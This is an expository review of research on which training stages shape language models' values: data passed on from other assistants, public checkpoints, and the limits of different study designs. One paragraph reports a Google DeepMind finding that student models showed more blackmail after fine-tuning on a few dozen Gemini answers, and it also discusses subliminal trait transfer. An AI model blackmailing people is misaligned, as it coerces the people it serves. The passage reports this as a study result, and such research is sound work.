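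The boundary between stages is not always clear. The base version of Olmo 3 was trained in three stages, and midtraining alone raised one of the 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores from 23.5 to 59.8, according to Ettinger and colleagues. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, counts the SFT for long reasoning as part of the "shared base" from which the Instruct and Think models branch. Ai2 kept that stage for the Instruct model because it improved mathematics and code without making answers longer. Under this definition, some of the effect of SFT would be attributed to the base model.

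The apparent effect of the first stage also depends on how researchers prompt the base model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models adapt their English to the user's. A score of 1 means that the replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the versions do, and 0 means that the replies do not differ. For informal English, base OLMo 2 7B scored 0.41 when the prompt used the chat format but only 0.02 in the comparison across models, which used a different prompt. After DPO, the score was 0.009. Post-training therefore appears to remove a strong tendency when the base model is tested in the chat format, but to change very little when it is tested with the other prompt.

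### Values passed on from other assistants

WildChat, the dataset that made Bhatia and colleagues' models more neutral, contains answers from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. When a Llama model learned neutrality from WildChat, the change happened during SFT, but the neutrality may have originally come from the human comparisons of answers used to train GPT-3.5. Bhatia and colleagues' experiment therefore shows which stage of a model's own training changed its values, but not which kind of training first produced them.

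Fine-tuning data often comes from models that have already gone through reinforcement learning. In Google DeepMind's study of SFT data, the original Olmo answers came from two such models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from R1, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards. In *Value Portrait*, the resulting model scores 0.72 on benevolence, close to R1 (0.78) and to Alibaba's own assistant of the same size (0.68). But it scores −0.12 on tradition, far from both R1 (−0.55) and Alibaba's assistant (−0.78). Even when both of a model's sources are known, it can be hard to tell which values came from which source.

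Liu, Xu and colleagues tested whether a leaning can pass from one model to another through answers unrelated to it. They trained pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models to lean in opposite directions, such as towards Democrats and towards Republicans. Each model then answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections: WinoGrande (common sense, with numbered options), MMLU (general knowledge, with lettered options) and GSM8K (school mathematics, worked out in free text). The researchers then fine-tuned small base models from three families on these answers.

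For each pair of teachers, they compared the two students on opinion questions. Both students started from the same model and saw the same questions, so a systematic gap between them has to come from the teachers' answers. The table gives the average difference in agreement scores, in percentage points:

| Model | Opinion questions covered in the teachers' training | Other opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
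| Llama 3.1 8B (teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (student) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B (student) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B (student) | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The students moved in their teachers' direction on average, but on the covered questions the gap between students was only 2% to 9% of the gap between their teachers. The Qwen student moved least, although it clearly copied its teachers in other ways. Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 68.9% to 29.6%, while the teachers averaged 40.9%.

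Some of this transfer may not involve opinions, because the survey training had partly taught the models to prefer certain option numbers. On WinoGrande, some teachers chose option 1 for 13% of the questions and others for 95%, although it was correct for 51%. A student that copied this preference could seem to have copied an opinion. The transfer also occurred with lettered options and free text, so a preference for certain numbers is unlikely to explain all of it.

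The experiment shows that answers on neutral subjects can carry a leaning, but not how strong a leaning ordinary SFT data carry. The teachers had learned little besides one-sided survey answers, which probably made their leanings stronger than a typical assistant's. But real SFT datasets can contain millions of answers instead of 5,000, and many of those answers give advice or discuss contested subjects directly.

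Developers cannot easily filter such traits out, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini 3 Flash's doubts about the year. The team also trained models on random mixes of answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from Olmo's data, and date confusion rose gradually with the share of Gemini answers. It took fewer Gemini answers to increase the rate of blackmail; using them for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts was enough. Those 89 prompts all came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the two answers to each was a refusal.

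One possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data because both started from the same parameters. The team considers this unlikely here because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. The transfer was also uneven, with students showing less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. The team also suggests that the model may use the answers left after filtering to infer what kind of assistant it is supposed to be.

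These results also cast doubt on the many attribution methods that trace a trait to its source by estimating what would happen if a few training examples were missing. If any sufficiently large part of the data can teach the trait, removing a few examples doesn't change it, and these methods wrongly indicate that none of the examples contributed.

### Which checkpoints outsiders can test

Two studies from October 2026 used the following models, which all have a public checkpoint from after SFT but before later training. There may be other such models.

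| Developer of the post-training | Models | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 | Ai2's own |
| Ai2 | Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 | Llama |
| Hugging Face | Zephyr | Mistral 7B |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | Hugging Face's own |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM2 | Its own |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek's own |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-Cascade | Qwen 3 |

For the main Qwen and DeepSeek models, Kou and colleagues could compare only the base and released versions. Some models in the table combine one company's base model with another's post-training. For example, Tülu 3 and Meta's own assistant share the Llama 3.1 base model, so pretraining cannot explain a difference between them.

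Outsiders can rerun training stages when a developer also publishes its data and settings. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers repeated the training of OLMo 2 1B from midtraining through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR to study how to detect whether a model had trained on a given text. They trained one model on altered data and a control on unaltered data, with the same post-training settings for both. The same approach could show how changing the opinions in one stage's training data affects the final model's values.

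Closed laboratories have published some comparisons between stages, but none tracks a commercial assistant's positions on contested questions from stage to stage. Google DeepMind compared Gemini's safety behaviour with and without the stages after SFT. In 2022, OpenAI tested GPT-3 alongside its SFT and RLHF versions, but mainly on helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity. In its 2026 work on alignment midtraining, OpenAI followed an experimental model through later stages. Anthropic used the coin-flip test to compare the base and released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not the stages in between.

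Most of the models that outsiders can test in this way are small. Those in *Coopshift* have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Kou and colleagues' main set has 32 billion. By comparison, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, and companies generally do not publish the sizes of the leading commercial assistants. Size may matter, because Han and colleagues found that larger models usually distinguish more sharply between values. The variance across the ten values was 0.002 for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.249 with 14 billion. A stage that barely changes a small model's value profile might change a large model's more, because the large model has a more definite profile to begin with.

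### What each study design can establish

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a base model with its released version | The net effect of all post-training | Which stage caused it |
| Compare released checkpoints from each stage | The change during each stage of one recipe | Whether a stage would have the same effect after different training |
| Leave out one stage or more | Whether the final result depends on those stages | Whether another stage would have had the same effect |
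| Repeat a stage with different data | The effect of that change in the data | Whether other base models would react in the same way |
| Vary base model, data and algorithm separately | The effect of each, and how they combine | Whether the results hold for much larger models |

Removing a stage can fail to reveal its influence when another stage has the same effect. Suppose the SFT data and the preference data each contain enough refusals to make a model cautious. Removing either stage would leave the model just as cautious, so a researcher who removed each one separately might conclude that neither mattered. The Gemini comparison has this limitation, because its similar scores do not show how the later stages would have changed a model with different SFT.

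Comparing checkpoints has a different weakness, because each released checkpoint comes from a single training run. Kou and colleagues repeated DPO on OLMo 2 1B with extra pairs that rewarded replies in the user's dialect. With 60,000 extra pairs, the tendency to match the user's dialect rose by 0.090 in one run and by 0.023 to 0.030 in the other three, so a researcher who had seen only the first run would have greatly overestimated the effect. Runs with 20,000 pairs or fewer showed no rise, and on their own would have led to the conclusion that preference data could not change this behaviour.

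A stage can also change a model in ways its answers do not reveal. The tuned models in the same study replied to almost everyone in standard English, so Kou and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to two versions of a reply, one in the user's variety of English and one in standard English, before and after DPO. In all ten models, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish. This result depended on correcting for how likely each reply had been beforehand; without the correction, OLMo 2 32B showed the opposite pattern. Preference tuning could cause a similar change even when a model's value score stays flat.

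Crossed experiments, which vary several factors separately, come closest to solving the attribution problem. Murthy and colleagues crossed two models, two preference datasets and two algorithms, and Itzhak and colleagues crossed two base models with two SFT datasets. These experiments can also show that a question has no general answer. For example, if a preference dataset raised support for immigration by 2 points in one base model and by 20 in another, the average of 11 points would describe neither, because the size of the effect would depend on the combination of model and data.

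Each added factor multiplies the number of training runs. Testing every combination of three base models, three SFT datasets, three preference datasets and three algorithms takes 81 runs, or 243 if each is repeated three times to measure chance variation. That many runs is realistic for models with a billion parameters but not for the largest ones.

If preference-tuned assistants wrote all the SFT data, even a fully crossed experiment would not rule out that their preference tuning had influenced the results through that data. Researchers could test for this influence directly with the public Olmo or Tülu checkpoints. They would collect one model's answers to the same prompts before and after preference tuning, then fine-tune two copies of a fresh base model, one on each set of answers. If the copies expressed different values over repeated runs, that would show that preference tuning had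 affected them through SFT.
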